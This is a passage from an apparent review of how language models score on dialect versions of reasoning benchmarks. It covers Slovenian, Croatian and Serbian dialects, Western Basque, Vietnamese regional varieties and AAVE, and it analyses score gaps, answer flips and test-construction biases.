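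The dictionary seems to have mattered more when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. Without the dictionary, asking for reasoning lowered the score in every dialect, by 11 points in Chakavian. The cereal item shows how this can happen. *Blago* usually means "treasure" in standard Croatian, but "bug" in the Chakavian item. GPT-4 translated the premise as a young woman finding treasure in her cereal, and misread *tiek*, "appetite", as "thread". It reasoned that neither alternative had much to do with treasure, and chose the milk because people pour milk on cereal. That choice was reasonable given the translation. With the English version, GPT-4 correctly explained that a bug would put the girl off her food.

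Adding the dictionary to the step-by-step prompt raised the score by 10 points on both Cerkno and Chakavian. That is 50 of 500 items, which is statistically significant no matter how many individual answers changed. But the prompt with the dictionary also told the model to translate the item into English before choosing, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gain. On Chakavian, the result was still slightly below that of the simple prompt. One reason may be that the dictionary's Chakavian comes mostly from the Kastav area, not from Žminj. The dictionary does not list "bug" as a meaning of *blago*.

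Chifu and colleagues report that asking for reasoning improved scores on the standard languages, and they interpret the drops on dialects as a sign that reasoning in a dialect is hard even for GPT-4. Perak and colleagues' results on the training items are more mixed. Reasoning helped on English and Serbian, made little difference on Croatian and Macedonian, and lowered scores by 4.7 points on standard Slovenian and 5.0 on the Cerkno dialect. It was clearly more harmful on the dialect than on the standard language only for Chakavian and Torlak.

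#### Extra training data

Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Data-Augmentation-Based Dialectal Adaptation for LLMs*, trained Aya-101 on additional items. They made some by swapping the premise and correct answer of COPA items, which turns a cause question into an effect question. They also had GPT-4 write new English items, which they used along with machine translations. For Chakavian, they had Anthropic's Claude 3 convert the Croatian training items, giving it a list of sound and spelling rules from an online language forum and some translated song lyrics.

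The conversion wasn't very good. For the cereal item, Claude 3 wrote "Divojka je našla buba u žitarican", while the human translator wrote "Mlada je našla neko blago va žitaricah". The ending of *žitarican* follows one of the forum's rules, but the translator from Žminj used a different ending. The rules probably describe the Chakavian of another area.

A different one of the five tuned versions did best in each dialect, beating plain prompting with four solved examples by only three items on Cerkno, two on Chakavian and four on Torlak. The method had looked better during development, when one version of the extra data raised Aya-101's accuracy on the 100 Cerkno validation items from 62% to 70%. On the 500 Cerkno test items, Aya-101 scored 68.2% with that version and 69.4% with prompting alone.

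### Global PIQA and newer models

CLASSLA, a Ljubljana-based research centre for South Slavic languages, keeps a public dashboard of model results, which it announced in February 2026 (Kuzman Pungeršek, 2026, *CLASSLA LLM Evaluation Dashboard for South Slavic Languages*). The dashboard covers several kinds of task in the standard languages and dialects, including COPA and a newer set of questions from Global PIQA. Global PIQA covered 116 languages and dialects at the end of 2025 (Kuzman Pungeršek, 2025, *CLASSLA Annual Recap*) and has since grown to 141.

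*Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) takes its format from PIQA, an English test of physical common sense, meaning knowledge of how everyday objects behave and what people can do with them. In the original part of Global PIQA, speakers of each variety wrote their own questions, many of them about local food or customs. The best model scored 100% in Croatian and 86% in Chakavian, but this difference is not an accuracy gap, because the two sets of questions are not parallel. About 24% of the Chakavian questions draw on local culture, compared with 8% of the Croatian ones. For Torlak and Serbian, the shares are about 60% and 5%.

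A newer part of the benchmark uses the same questions in every variety, so it can measure gaps between varieties. Two native English speakers wrote four-choice questions with as little local culture in them as possible. Google's Gemini models translated these into 131 varieties, and at least one native speaker of each variety corrected the translations and confirmed that the answer still held. After this check, the team dropped six questions from all varieties, leaving 103. One of the six depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both.

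These are the best scores that any model achieved on the parallel questions:

| Standard | Best score (%) | Dialect | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian | 100 | Cerkno | 93 |
| Slovenian | 100 | Prlekija | 99 |
| Croatian | 99 | Chakavian | 91 |
| Serbian | 100 | Torlak, Cyrillic script | 98 |
| Serbian | 100 | Torlak, Latin script | 100 |

Prlekija is a region in northeastern Slovenia with its own dialect. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were current in spring 2026. The best scores in a standard language and its dialect may come from different models, so the difference between them isn't always the gap of a single model. It is, however, the minimum gap for any model with the top score in the standard language. Whichever model scored 99% in Croatian scored at most 91% in Chakavian, so its gap was at least 8 points. Any model that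 scored 100% in Slovenian had a gap of at least 7 points in Cerkno.

Those gaps are only seven or eight questions, but they are unlikely to be due to chance. The model that answered every standard Slovenian question correctly could have no beneficial flips, and seven harmful flips with no beneficial ones would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The Croatian model got one question wrong in the standard version, so it had at most one beneficial flip. If it had one, it also had at least nine harmful flips, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. In Torlak, the difference is two questions in Cyrillic and none in Latin script, so there is no evidence of a gap.

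The best models now do far better on questions in the Cerkno dialect than GPT-4 did in 2024. With four possible answers, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a score of 93% corresponds to a model that reliably answers about 91% of the questions and guesses the rest. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 on the COPA items, without examples, was 19%. However, the two tests use different questions, and their dialect versions were made differently. The COPA translators wrote their own sentences, while the people who worked on *Global PIQA* corrected drafts generated by Gemini. If those drafts leaned towards standard Slovenian or Croatian and the correctors changed only what was wrong, the questions may be easier for a model than what people in Idrija or Žminj would write.

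## Physical commonsense in standard and Western Basque

For Global PIQA, native speakers corrected Gemini's drafts. BasPhyCo, a Basque test of physical common sense, relies even more on a language model, Latxa, which converted the whole test into Western Basque. Latxa scored almost as well on this version as on the standard one, while its parent model, Llama, did much worse in dialect. In *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) see this as a sign that training on a language also helps a model with its dialects. But Latxa may have done well in dialect simply because it wrote that version of the test.

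Basque has about a million speakers and no known related languages. Its standard form dates from 1968 and draws mostly on the central dialects. Western Basque, spoken in Biscay and western Gipuzkoa, differs from the standard in vocabulary, word endings and verb forms. Unlike the dialects in DIALECT-COPA, it has its own written rules. *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) lists news sites and minutes of the Biscayan parliament among the texts in Western Basque.

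### Three questions about each story

BasPhyCo has 356 stories, each five short sentences long. They come from GITA, an Italian dataset that a professional linguist wrote, and the researchers translated them into standard Basque by hand. Of these stories, 117 are plausible, and the other 239 are altered copies in which something is physically implausible.

In one plausible story, George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave and turns the microwave on. The water gets hot, and he puts a tea bag in it. One altered copy swaps the first two sentences, so George puts the glass in the microwave before he fills it. Another replaces a sentence so that the water gets cold. The test has 122 stories with swapped sentences and 117 with a replaced sentence. Each sentence is possible on its own, so a model has to relate the sentences to one another.

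Some answers are debatable. George could pour water into a glass that is already in the microwave, or take the glass out again without the story mentioning it. Bengoetxea and colleagues do not report how well Basque speakers do on either version.

A model answers three questions, and an answer counts only if the model also got the earlier ones right:

- *Is the story plausible?* The score is the share of all 356 stories that the model judges correctly.
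- *Which sentences conflict?* In the swapped story, these are the first two. The score is a share of the 239 implausible stories.
- *Which physical state is involved?* The model chooses from 14 states, such as location, power or whether something is open. For the water that gets cold, the answer is temperature. The score is again a share of the 239.

Meta released Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, in 2024. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained it further on 4.3 million Basque documents and a set of English instructions to make Latxa-3.1-70B, which they describe in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*. Both models received three solved examples before each question.

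| | Standard (%) | Western (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | | | |
| Judge the story | 84.83 | 74.16 | 10.67 |
| Find the conflict | 47.70 | 35.56 | 12.14 |
| Name the state | 26.78 | 17.57 | 9.21 |
| **Latxa-3.1-70B** | | | |
| Judge the story | 81.46 | 80.34 | 1.12 |
| Find the conflict | 48.12 | 46.86 | 1.26 |
| Name the state | 30.54 | 28.03 | 2.51 |

On the first question, Llama got 38 fewer stories right in Western Basque than in standard Basque. By McNemar's test, this drop is statistically significant however many individual answers flipped, but the test somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats the stories as independent. They come in groups that share most of their sentences, so one misunderstood word can cause several errors. Latxa got four fewer stories right, which is not statistically significant. Even if only four answers flipped, they would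 all flip in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

### Where Llama fails in dialect

The three scores make it possible to see at which question a model fails. These are the numbers of implausible stories that each model still had right after each question:

| Of 239 implausible stories | Llama, standard | Llama, Western | Latxa, standard | Latxa, Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged implausible | 200 | 172 | 195 | 194 |
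| Conflict also found | 114 | 85 | 115 | 112 |
| State also named | 64 | 42 | 73 | 67 |
| Conflicts found ÷ stories judged implausible | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| States named ÷ conflicts found | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The last row shows that Llama was worse in dialect at naming the state even when it had found the conflict, but most of its loss came from the first two questions. It named the state in 64 stories in standard Basque and 42 in Western Basque. If the ratio in the last row had stayed at 0.56, it would have named the state in 48 Western stories, so the first two questions account for about 16 of the 22 lost stories.

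The late loss comes entirely from stories with swapped sentences. For those, Llama named the state in 22 of the 39 conflicts it had found in standard Basque, but in only 8 of 25 in Western. For stories with a replaced sentence, the share hardly changed (42 of 75 and 34 of 60). Swapped sentences require more inference than a replaced sentence, which can indicate the state directly, as "cold" does. These counts are small. The Western stories that reached the third question were also probably the easier ones, so the true late loss may be larger.

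Llama lost stories at only the first two questions when the language changed from Italian to standard Basque, but at all three when the dialect changed from standard to Western Basque. In Italian, it rejected 220 implausible stories and found the conflict in 156 of them, a share of 0.71 compared with 0.57 in standard Basque. The share of states it named was 0.56 in both Italian and standard Basque.

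Among the physical states with more than ten cases, Latxa's score fell most on power (whether a device is on or off), from 36% in standard Basque to 14% in Western Basque, on 36 cases. The Western version uses a different verb for switching something off, *amatatu* instead of *itzali*, which may explain the drop, but nobody has tested this.

### More "implausible" answers

A single accuracy figure can hide a change in how a model answers. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, lost only 1.4 points on the first question, about as little as Latxa. Its correct answers were distributed very differently in the two varieties:

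| Gemma-2-9B, correct answers | Standard | Western | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible stories (117) | 87 (74.36%) | 69 (58.97%) | −18 |
| Swapped sentences (122) | 63 (51.64%) | 81 (66.39%) | +18 |
| Replaced sentence (117) | 85 (72.65%) | 80 (68.38%) | −5 |
| All stories (356) | 235 (66.01%) | 230 (64.61%) | −5 |

Assuming Gemma always gave one of the two answers, it called 178 stories implausible in standard Basque and 209 in Western Basque. Most of the stories are implausible, so these answers made up for most of its errors on the plausible ones.

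Gemma rejected 18 more swapped stories in dialect than in standard Basque, but it was hardly better at finding the conflicting sentences, which it identified in 17 dialect stories and 16 standard ones. The unfamiliar wording may have made it more likely to judge any story implausible, including the sensible ones.

A model that called every story implausible would score 67.1%, which is more than any model except Llama-3.1-70B and Latxa-3.1-70B managed in either variety of Basque. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

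balanced accuracy = (share of implausible stories rejected + share of plausible stories accepted) / 2

A model that always gives the same answer then scores 50%, whichever answer it gives.

| Model | Accuracy gap (points) | Balanced accuracy, standard (%) | Balanced accuracy, Western (%) | Balanced gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.67 | 85.43 | 75.30 | 10.13 |
| Latxa-3.1-70B | 1.12 | 81.39 | 79.90 | 1.49 |
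| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.18 | 61.87 | 57.27 | 4.60 |
| Latxa-3.1-8B | 1.97 | 69.47 | 66.70 | 2.77 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.49 | 66.08 | 61.42 | 4.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.40 | 68.14 | 63.17 | 4.97 |

By this measure, Gemma-2-9B lost 5 points, about as much as the larger Gemma and the smaller Llama. The two Latxa models had the smallest gaps. Minerva-7B, a model for Italian, got seven more stories right in Western than in standard Basque, but its balanced accuracy was about 48% in both, no better than guessing.

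### A dialect version that Latxa wrote

Latxa-3.1-70B produced the Western version from a prompt with one worked example. The prompt allowed non-standard spelling and asked for text as close to speech as possible. These sentences come from one of the stories:

| Standard | Western version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Elur lorategian dago | Elur lorategixen dago | Elur is in the garden |
| Jonek lorategiko atea ireki du | Jonek lorategiko atie zabaldu dau | Jon has opened the garden gate |
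| Elurrek alde egin du | Elurrek ospa egin dau | Elur has run off |

A linguist who speaks Basque natively checked the result. Many changes were real features of the dialect, such as *prakak* for *galtzak* ("trousers") and the ending *-gaz* for *-kin* ("with"). Others were not:

- *Invented words.* *Mugikorra* ("phone") became *mobillora*, and *tomate* became *totame*. Bengoetxea and colleagues report that such words were very rare.
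- *Invented sound changes.* *Sagar* ("apple") lost its last letter, as if that were how people in Biscay pronounce it.
- *Grammar errors.* In "Teknikarixak ez dau oraindiño etorri" ("The technician has not arrived yet"), the final *-k* on the first word marks the subject of a verb that takes an object, which "arrive" does not. In "indiolarrak hartu dau", about taking turkeys, the noun is plural but the verb form is singular.

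According to the paper's conclusion, people edited the text afterwards, but they probably missed some errors. The *Catalog* quotes the sentence about the technician without the extra *-k*, but still with the auxiliary *dau*, which, like the *-k*, belongs with verbs that take an object.

For the *Catalog*, two native speakers of Western Basque compared 540 pairs of sentences drawn from the standard version, Latxa's version and a newer version with more regular spelling. They never chose a standard sentence as the more Western one. This shows that Latxa's changes are recognisably Western, but not that anyone would say the sentences. The speakers also noticed errors, as well as some sentences that Latxa had left unchanged, such as "Koldo esnatu da" ("Koldo has woken up"), and these unchanged sentences make the dialect version easier for every model.

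The errors, however, may not be equally hard for every model. If Latxa tends to write *totame* for "tomato", it may also be better than Llama at recognising the word. More generally, Latxa's version consists of wording to which Latxa assigns a high probability. Rewriting by grammatical rules would not favour one model in this way.

Two studies have measured such an advantage in other settings. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages in languages with little online text, such as Bemba and Aymara. Each model then translated all the passages into English, and a separate program scored the translations. Each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own passages than on the others'. But these models chose what to write about, whereas Latxa only reworded existing stories.

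In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to Latxa's, in which models paraphrased questions that people had written. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models, to cancel out the effect of wording that was harder for all of them. This ratio rose by an average of 0.02 in mathematics and 0.006 in language understanding when a model had paraphrased the questions itself. The same calculation for Latxa-3.1-70B, using the eight models in the BasPhyCo paper, gives 1.33 in standard Basque and 1.38 in Western, a rise of 0.05.

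An advantage of the size that Yuan and colleagues found would therefore explain less than half of Latxa's relative gain. But the advantage could be larger in a Basque dialect than in English, the language of their questions. Xu and colleagues found that models favour their own texts most in languages with little training data, where each model relies on a narrow set of phrases.

### Dialect sentences that people wrote

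An earlier dataset from the same group avoids the problem. In *Lost in Variation?* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2025), 12 native speakers rewrote 621 standard Basque items in their own dialects, producing 894 versions. Each item has two statements, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. About two thirds of the versions are in the Central dialect, and 240 are in Western.

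Across five prompts, Llama-3.1-70B scored 5.0 to 11.5 points lower on the dialect versions than on the standard ones, and Gemma-2-27B scored 5.7 to 8.9 points lower. Llama's gap was smallest with a prompt that yielded only 38.8% accuracy on the standard items, where guessing would yield 33%. Some items appear in several dialect versions, so the comparison is slightly uneven. With the repeats removed, Gemma's best prompt yielded 68.28% on the standard items and 60.39% on the dialect ones. This drop of 49 correct answers out of 621 is statistically significant regardless of how many individual answers changed between versions.

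Latxa's mistakes therefore do not fully explain Llama's difficulty with Basque dialects. Llama lost about as much on sentences by native speakers, even though most of those were in a dialect closer to the standard. Latxa's own small gap is in doubt, because Bengoetxea and colleagues did not include Latxa in the 2025 tests.

Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025), in *BERnaT*, provide some independent evidence on whether training in Basque helps. They trained models from scratch on the Basque texts used to train Latxa. Almost all of this text is standard Basque, and non-standard sentences make up 3% or less of the average document in every source except a small set of books. After further training on 392,000 inference examples in Basque, the largest model scored 74.93% on the 621 standard items and 74.05% on the dialect versions. It did nearly as well on dialects it had hardly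 seen, as Bengoetxea and colleagues' explanation predicts.

The two smaller models in the series lost more, 2.1 and 3.2 points. XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual model with no special focus on Basque, lost 2.4 points after training on the same kind of examples. The small gaps may therefore be due more to the inference examples than to the Basque texts. Fine-tuned models also had small gaps in the Indonesian results.

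Running Llama and Latxa on the same human-written Western sentences would show how much of Latxa's advantage remains on a test it did not write. The *Catalog* now provides suitable material, with about 5,000 inference items in each of three dialects, but each dialect has only one writer. The Western writer mostly kept the standard word order, and the Western sentences differ from the standard ones by about 16 single-character edits on average. The Central writer often reordered words, and the average is about 25. By this measure, the Western sentences are closer to standard Basque than the Central ones, although dialectologists consider Western the more distant dialect.

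## Six regional rewrites of each Vietnamese question

When a question has only one dialect version, a lower score on it could be due to the dialect, or simply to the change of wording. VialectBench, a Vietnamese benchmark from August 2026, makes these easier to tell apart because every question comes in six regional versions. It has 400 items in standard Vietnamese, and people wrote all 2,400 dialect versions. The items cover four tasks, with 100 items each:

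- *Emotion recognition.* The model names the emotion in a social media comment.
- *Inference.* The model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- *Question answering.* The model finds the answer in a passage. Only the question is in dialect, and the passage stays in standard Vietnamese.
- *Multiple choice.* The model picks one of several answers.

The emotion and question-answering items come from two older datasets, both also part of *VLUE* (2024), a general test of Vietnamese. VialectBench used a dialect lexicon to pick items with words that vary by region. Models' scores would probably drop less on ordinary Vietnamese text, where such words are rarer.

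### Northern, Southern and Central Vietnamese

Standard Vietnamese is based on the speech of Hanoi, in the north. VialectBench has one Northern version of each item, one Southern version and four Central ones, numbered 1 to 4 here. These sentences show how much the regions can differ. They come from Facebook comments that Ta, Dinh and Nguyen (2026), in *ViDia2Std*, paired with standard versions:

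| | Central | Southern |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Gấy tau nỏ biết mi mô | Chị muốn dìa là dìa chớ ước gì chèn? |
| Standard | Vợ tao không biết mày đâu | Chị muốn về là về chứ ước gì trời? |
| Word for word | wife my not know you at-all | older-sister want go-home then go-home but wish what heavens |
| Meaning | My wife doesn't know you | If you want to go home, just go. Why wish for it? |

The Central sentence shares only *biết*, "know", with its standard version. The other five standard words are also common in the south, so a Southerner could write the standard version too. Some Central words also look like unrelated standard ones. For example, *răng* means "why" or "how" in Central Vietnamese but "tooth" in the standard language.

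Many Vietnamese from other regions find some Central dialects hard to understand, mainly because of words like these. Ta and colleagues' nine trained annotators disagreed about some of them, even though they were native speakers from the three regions and had dialect dictionaries. A sentence counted as agreed only if all the annotators gave equivalent standard words for every dialect word in it. Agreement was 82% for Central sentences, 85% for Southern and 86% for Northern. A model that does worse on the Central versions may therefore have the same trouble as a reader from Hanoi.

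### The drop by region and task

The developers tested ten models and report an average drop of 2.82%. This is in percentage points, because it is the plain average of the six regional gaps. The models averaged 62.2% on the standard items, so the relative drop is about 4.5%. The first row of this table gives the average standard score in per cent, and the others give the gaps in points:

| | Multiple choice | Inference | Question answering | Emotion | All tasks |
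|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 86.7 | 50.4 | 70.4 | 41.4 | 62.2 |
| Northern | 0.30 | −1.50 | 0.21 | −0.70 | −0.42 |
| Southern | 1.80 | 2.40 | 2.33 | 0.70 | 1.81 |
| Central 1 | 3.50 | 1.60 | 4.02 | −0.20 | 2.23 |
| Central 2 | 3.30 | 1.40 | 8.31 | 5.90 | 4.73 |
| Central 3 | 4.30 | 4.20 | 9.76 | 6.40 | 6.17 |
| Central 4 | 2.10 | 0.60 | 6.65 | 0.40 | 2.44 |
| All regions | 2.55 | 1.45 | 5.21 | 2.08 | 2.82 |

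The overall average depends heavily on which dialects are included. Four of the six versions are Central, but by one common estimate only about 10% of Vietnamese speakers use a Central dialect, compared with 45% each for Northern and Southern dialects. Weighting the regions by those shares would reduce the average drop to about one point.

Question answering has the largest drop. It is scored by F1, which gives partial credit when a model's answer shares some words with the correct one. The developers suggest that dialect makes it harder for a model to match the question to the right part of the standard-language passage. The question words may be part of the problem, because "where", "which" and "why" are usually *đâu*, *nào* and *tại sao* in both the north and the south, but *mô*, *mồ* and *răng* in Central Vietnamese. A model that can't interpret these words may find the right sentence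 in the passage but fail to pick out the answer.

A single model's result on one task is much less reliable than these averages. By *PolyRoute*'s rule of thumb, if a model flips on 10% of the items, a 100-item test can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Averaging over ten models helps, but they all answered the same questions, so a few badly worded rewrites could lower every model's score.

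### Which tasks need common sense

None of the four tasks specifically tests common sense, as COPA does. Question answering probably requires the least, because the answer is in the passage. Emotion recognition can require a lot, since people often describe what happened and leave the reader to work out how they feel. How much a multiple-choice question requires depends on its subject.

Inference tasks often draw on everyday knowledge, but they also test other skills. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes an English dataset in the same format, whose writers tried to fool a model with their examples. "Reasoning and facts" was one of six types of inference in its classification. In the first two rounds of writing, more than 30% of the examples involved numbers, mostly in dates and ages.

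Relative to what the models scored above guessing, dialect lowered performance by similar amounts on question answering and inference, although the table shows the largest gap for the former and the smallest for the latter. On inference, the models' average score on standard Vietnamese was 50.4%, only 17 points better than guessing, and the drop of 1.45 points is about 8.5% of that margin. On question answering, where guessing would earn almost nothing, the drop is about 7.4% of the score. The gaps in the table therefore don't establish that dialect affects reading more than reasoning.

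The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored exactly 33% on inference in standard Vietnamese and in all six dialects. It probably gave the same answer every time, so its gap of zero does not measure how well it handles dialect.

### Differences between models

The tests included small open models, two of them made for Vietnamese or Southeast Asian languages, and GPT-4o in its August 2024 version. None was a leading model by the time the benchmark appeared. These are the results for six of the ten:

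| Model | Standard score (%) | Average gap (points) | Central 3 gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.8 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 62.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.8 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Vistral-7B | 51.3 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.2 |

Nine of the ten models did worst on Central 3. The exception, GPT-4o, did slightly worse on the Southern version, where it lost 2.0 points. Excluding question answering, Qwen2.5-3B got 30 fewer of 300 items right on Central 3 than in standard Vietnamese, a statistically significant drop regardless of how many individual answers changed. GPT-4o got six fewer right, which would be significant only if no other answers had changed.

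GPT-4o's results also suggest, indirectly, that most of the question-answering rewrites kept their meaning. It scored 86.2% on the Central 2 questions and 83.2% on the standard ones, while Mistral-7B fell from 54.3% on the standard questions to 30.5% on the Central 2 ones. If careless rewriting had spoiled many questions, GPT-4o should have lost points too. The evidence is weaker for inference, where GPT-4o scored 2 to 5 points lower on every Central and Southern version. A slight change of meaning can change the correct answer from "follows" to "does neither", so a few of those losses could come from the rewriting.

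Vistral is a version of Mistral with further training in Vietnamese, much as Latxa is a version of Llama with further training in Basque. Vistral's average gap is small partly because it scored only 19% on inference in standard Vietnamese, well below guessing, which left little room to fall. In question answering, where its standard score left room for a large drop, it lost an average of 5.8 points on the Central versions, compared with 16.8 for Mistral. People wrote these questions, so Vistral had no advantage like the one Latxa may have had on a test it generated itself. Vistral's smaller loss therefore supports the idea that training on a language helps with its dialects. SeaLLMs, a model for Southeast Asian languages, supports it less, since its gap of 2.5 points is close to the average for all ten models.

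### Harmful flips in the Central versions

On average, 6.54% of the answers were right in standard Vietnamese but wrong in a Central version, the highest rate of harmful flips for any region. The average accuracy gap for the Central versions is only 3.9 points because other answers, probably about 2.7%, changed from wrong to right. That estimate is rough because the developers required an exact match when counting flips in question answering, but used F1 for the scores.

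For 400 questions, these rates mean about 26 harmful flips and 11 beneficial ones, a net loss of about 16 correct answers. The overall average gap of 2.82 points is even smaller because it includes the Southern version, where the gap was 1.8 points, and the Northern version, where the models did slightly better than on the standard questions.

Flips are a better guide than the gap to how much a model's answers depend on wording, but they overstate it somewhat, because some answers flip even when the question stays the same. The developers turned off random sampling, but Hu and colleagues found that such flips still occur without it.

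### A missing control

Because all six versions come from the same 400 questions, comparing two dialects removes any effect that rewording has on both:

Central 3 gap − Northern gap = 6.17 − (−0.42) = 6.59 points

Suppose any rewording lowers a model's score by one point, perhaps because the model has seen the original item in training. That point is in both gaps, so it cancels out. The remaining 6.59 points come from something that differs between the Northern and Central 3 versions, most likely the dialect, but possibly the writers' habits or how much of each sentence they changed.

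Paraphrases in standard Vietnamese that changed about as much of each question as the Central writers did would help separate the effect of dialect from that of rewording. If models lost two points on these paraphrases and six on a Central version, about four of the six points would be due to the dialect. All 2,400 rewrites in VialectBench are in dialect, so the average drop of 2.82 points could include some effect of rewording.

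The Northern versions are the closest thing to a control for rewording, because their dialects are nearest to the standard. The models improved slightly on them, which suggests that rewording alone does little harm. But Northern writers may have needed to change fewer words, and a lightly edited sentence is a poor control for one like the sentence about the wife, which had five of its six words replaced. The developers report that the dialect versions are nearly the same length as the standard ones, but that doesn't show how many words the writers changed.

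### Misread words or wrong inferences

A model can fail a dialect item because it misreads a word, or because it understands the words and still draws the wrong conclusion. One way to tell is to convert the item back to the standard language and ask again. If the model then answers correctly, the dialect wording was probably the obstacle. VialectBench does not include this test and notes that it is unknown how much of the gap the conversion would remove.

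Ta and colleagues did test this, for translation and for judging whether a comment is positive, negative or neutral. Four systems translated the Central sentence "Gấy tau nỏ biết mi mô" into English, and all of them left out the word for "wife". Gemini 2.5 Flash gave "I don't know where you are", apparently because *mô* often means "where". Claude Sonnet 4 gave "I don't know what you're saying". All four translated the standard version correctly, so the dialect words caused the errors.

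For the sentiment test, Ta and colleagues trained a program to convert dialect into standard Vietnamese, then ran 1,603 comments through a sentiment model before and after conversion:

| | Comments | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both forms | 731 | 45.6 |
| Right only after conversion | 265 | 16.5 |
| Right only in dialect | 80 | 5.0 |
| Wrong in both forms | 527 | 32.9 |

Converting the comments from dialect to standard language raised accuracy from 50.6% to 62.1%, a highly significant difference. Going from standard to dialect, 265 comments changed from right to wrong (harmful flips) and 80 changed from wrong to right (beneficial flips). Two language models supplied the "correct" labels, so some of the labels may be wrong.

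The sentiment model labelled about 2.7 times as many comments positive as it should have before conversion, and about 1.9 times as many afterwards. As with Gemma's "implausible" answers in Basque, the dialect seems to have pushed the model towards one answer. This may also be why positive comments were the only group on which the model did slightly worse after conversion, because a model that often answers "positive" will get most of them right even if it doesn't understand them.

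Conversion also made some translations worse. Across six translation systems and 600 sentences, Ta and colleagues found 252 cases in which a language model acting as judge accepted the translation from dialect but rejected the one made after conversion. They traced only 44 of these to mistakes in the conversion. In another 118, the system mistranslated a correct standard sentence. In the remaining 90, more than a third of the total, the two translations were equally good but the judge gave them different verdicts.

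These results show that unfamiliar words cause many errors. But translation and sentiment tasks involve less inference than a COPA item, so the results can't show whether a model that understands a dialect premise still reasons less well from it than from the standard version.

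## Logic, mathematics, code and planning in African American Vernacular English

Translating a comment or judging its mood takes little inference, but most of the problems in ReDial take several steps to solve. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *One Language, Many Gaps*, the first version of their paper, introduced it as a set of 1,216 parallel pairs in standard English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The items come from seven established tests:

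- *Code* (314 items, from HumanEval and MBPP). The model writes a short Python function, which has to pass a set of automatic checks.
- *Logic* (362 items, from LogicBench and FOLIO). The model decides what follows from some premises.
- *Mathematics* (300 items, from GSM8K and SVAMP). These are school word problems.
- *Planning* (240 items, from AsyncHow). The model works out the shortest time in which someone could finish a task.

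ReDial therefore tests reasoning much more broadly than common sense. Most items include the facts needed to answer them, and some of the logic items rule out using any others. One item gives the premises that bears in zoos are not wild and that some bears are in zoos. The task is to determine whether "Not all bears are wild" must be true, "assuming no other commonsense or world knowledge".

These lines come from a planning item about going fishing for the first time:

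| | Standard English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | buy a fishing pole (5 minutes) | Cop a fishing pole (5 minutes) |
| Step 5 | drive to a lake (20 minutes) | Head out to a lake (20 minutes) |
| Ordering rule | Step 2 must precede step 3 | You gotta deal with 2 before hittin' the 3 |
| Question | What is the shortest possible time to complete this task? | What the shortest time be to knock this task out? |

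The other steps are driving to the shop (10 minutes), comparing poles (30), buying bait (5) and renting a boat (15). All six steps add up to 85 minutes. But resources in the item are also infinite, so one person can buy the bait while another buys the pole, and the answer is 80.

### How the speakers rewrote the items

The 13 writers described themselves as proficient speakers of AAVE. For the code items, the team hired people with a background in computer science. Of the 11 writers who gave personal details, all were 23 to 35 years old and had university degrees, and nine were men. Older speakers, or speakers with less schooling, might have written quite differently.

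One person rewrote each item. The writers could add fillers and ignore the grammar of standard English, but they had to keep numbers, units, names and code unchanged. To discourage them from using AI tools, the team blocked copying and pasting on the website where they worked.

The writers edited one another's work for naturalness. People who do not speak AAVE then compared the meanings of the two versions, and GPT-4o made a final check. The researchers re-examined by hand any pair that GPT-4o rejected three times out of three. These checks on meaning were more thorough than DIALECT-COPA's, but Lin and colleagues report no human scores either.

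Some flawed items remained in the dataset. In one dialect problem, a man sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and on Sunday he sells "15 more boxes of apple pie". The second statement has to mean 15 boxes in all, because 15 more than on Saturday would contradict the first. GPT-4o read it as 15 more than on Saturday, reached the contradiction and failed to solve the problem. Lin and colleagues treat this as a sign that dialect limits the model's reasoning, but "more" could mislead a person too, and this use of it is not specific to AAVE.

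*The Dialect Tax*, which reuses the items, reports other faults in them. It removed 15 duplicate planning items and one duplicate code item. It also repaired several code questions damaged by a faulty automatic replacement, including one that referred to the "newman conway python_function" instead of the Newman–Conway sequence.

### Results from 2024

Lin and colleagues eventually tested 13 models, all of them now several generations old. With no examples and no request to reason, the models averaged 59.7% on the standard items and 52.9% on the dialect ones, a gap of 6.8 points. These are the results for some of them, with the change in the number of correct answers from standard English to AAVE:

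| Model | Standard (%) | AAVE (%) | Code | Logic | Mathematics | Planning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | +2 | −23 | −7 | −4 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | +11 | −27 | −12 | −39 | −67 |
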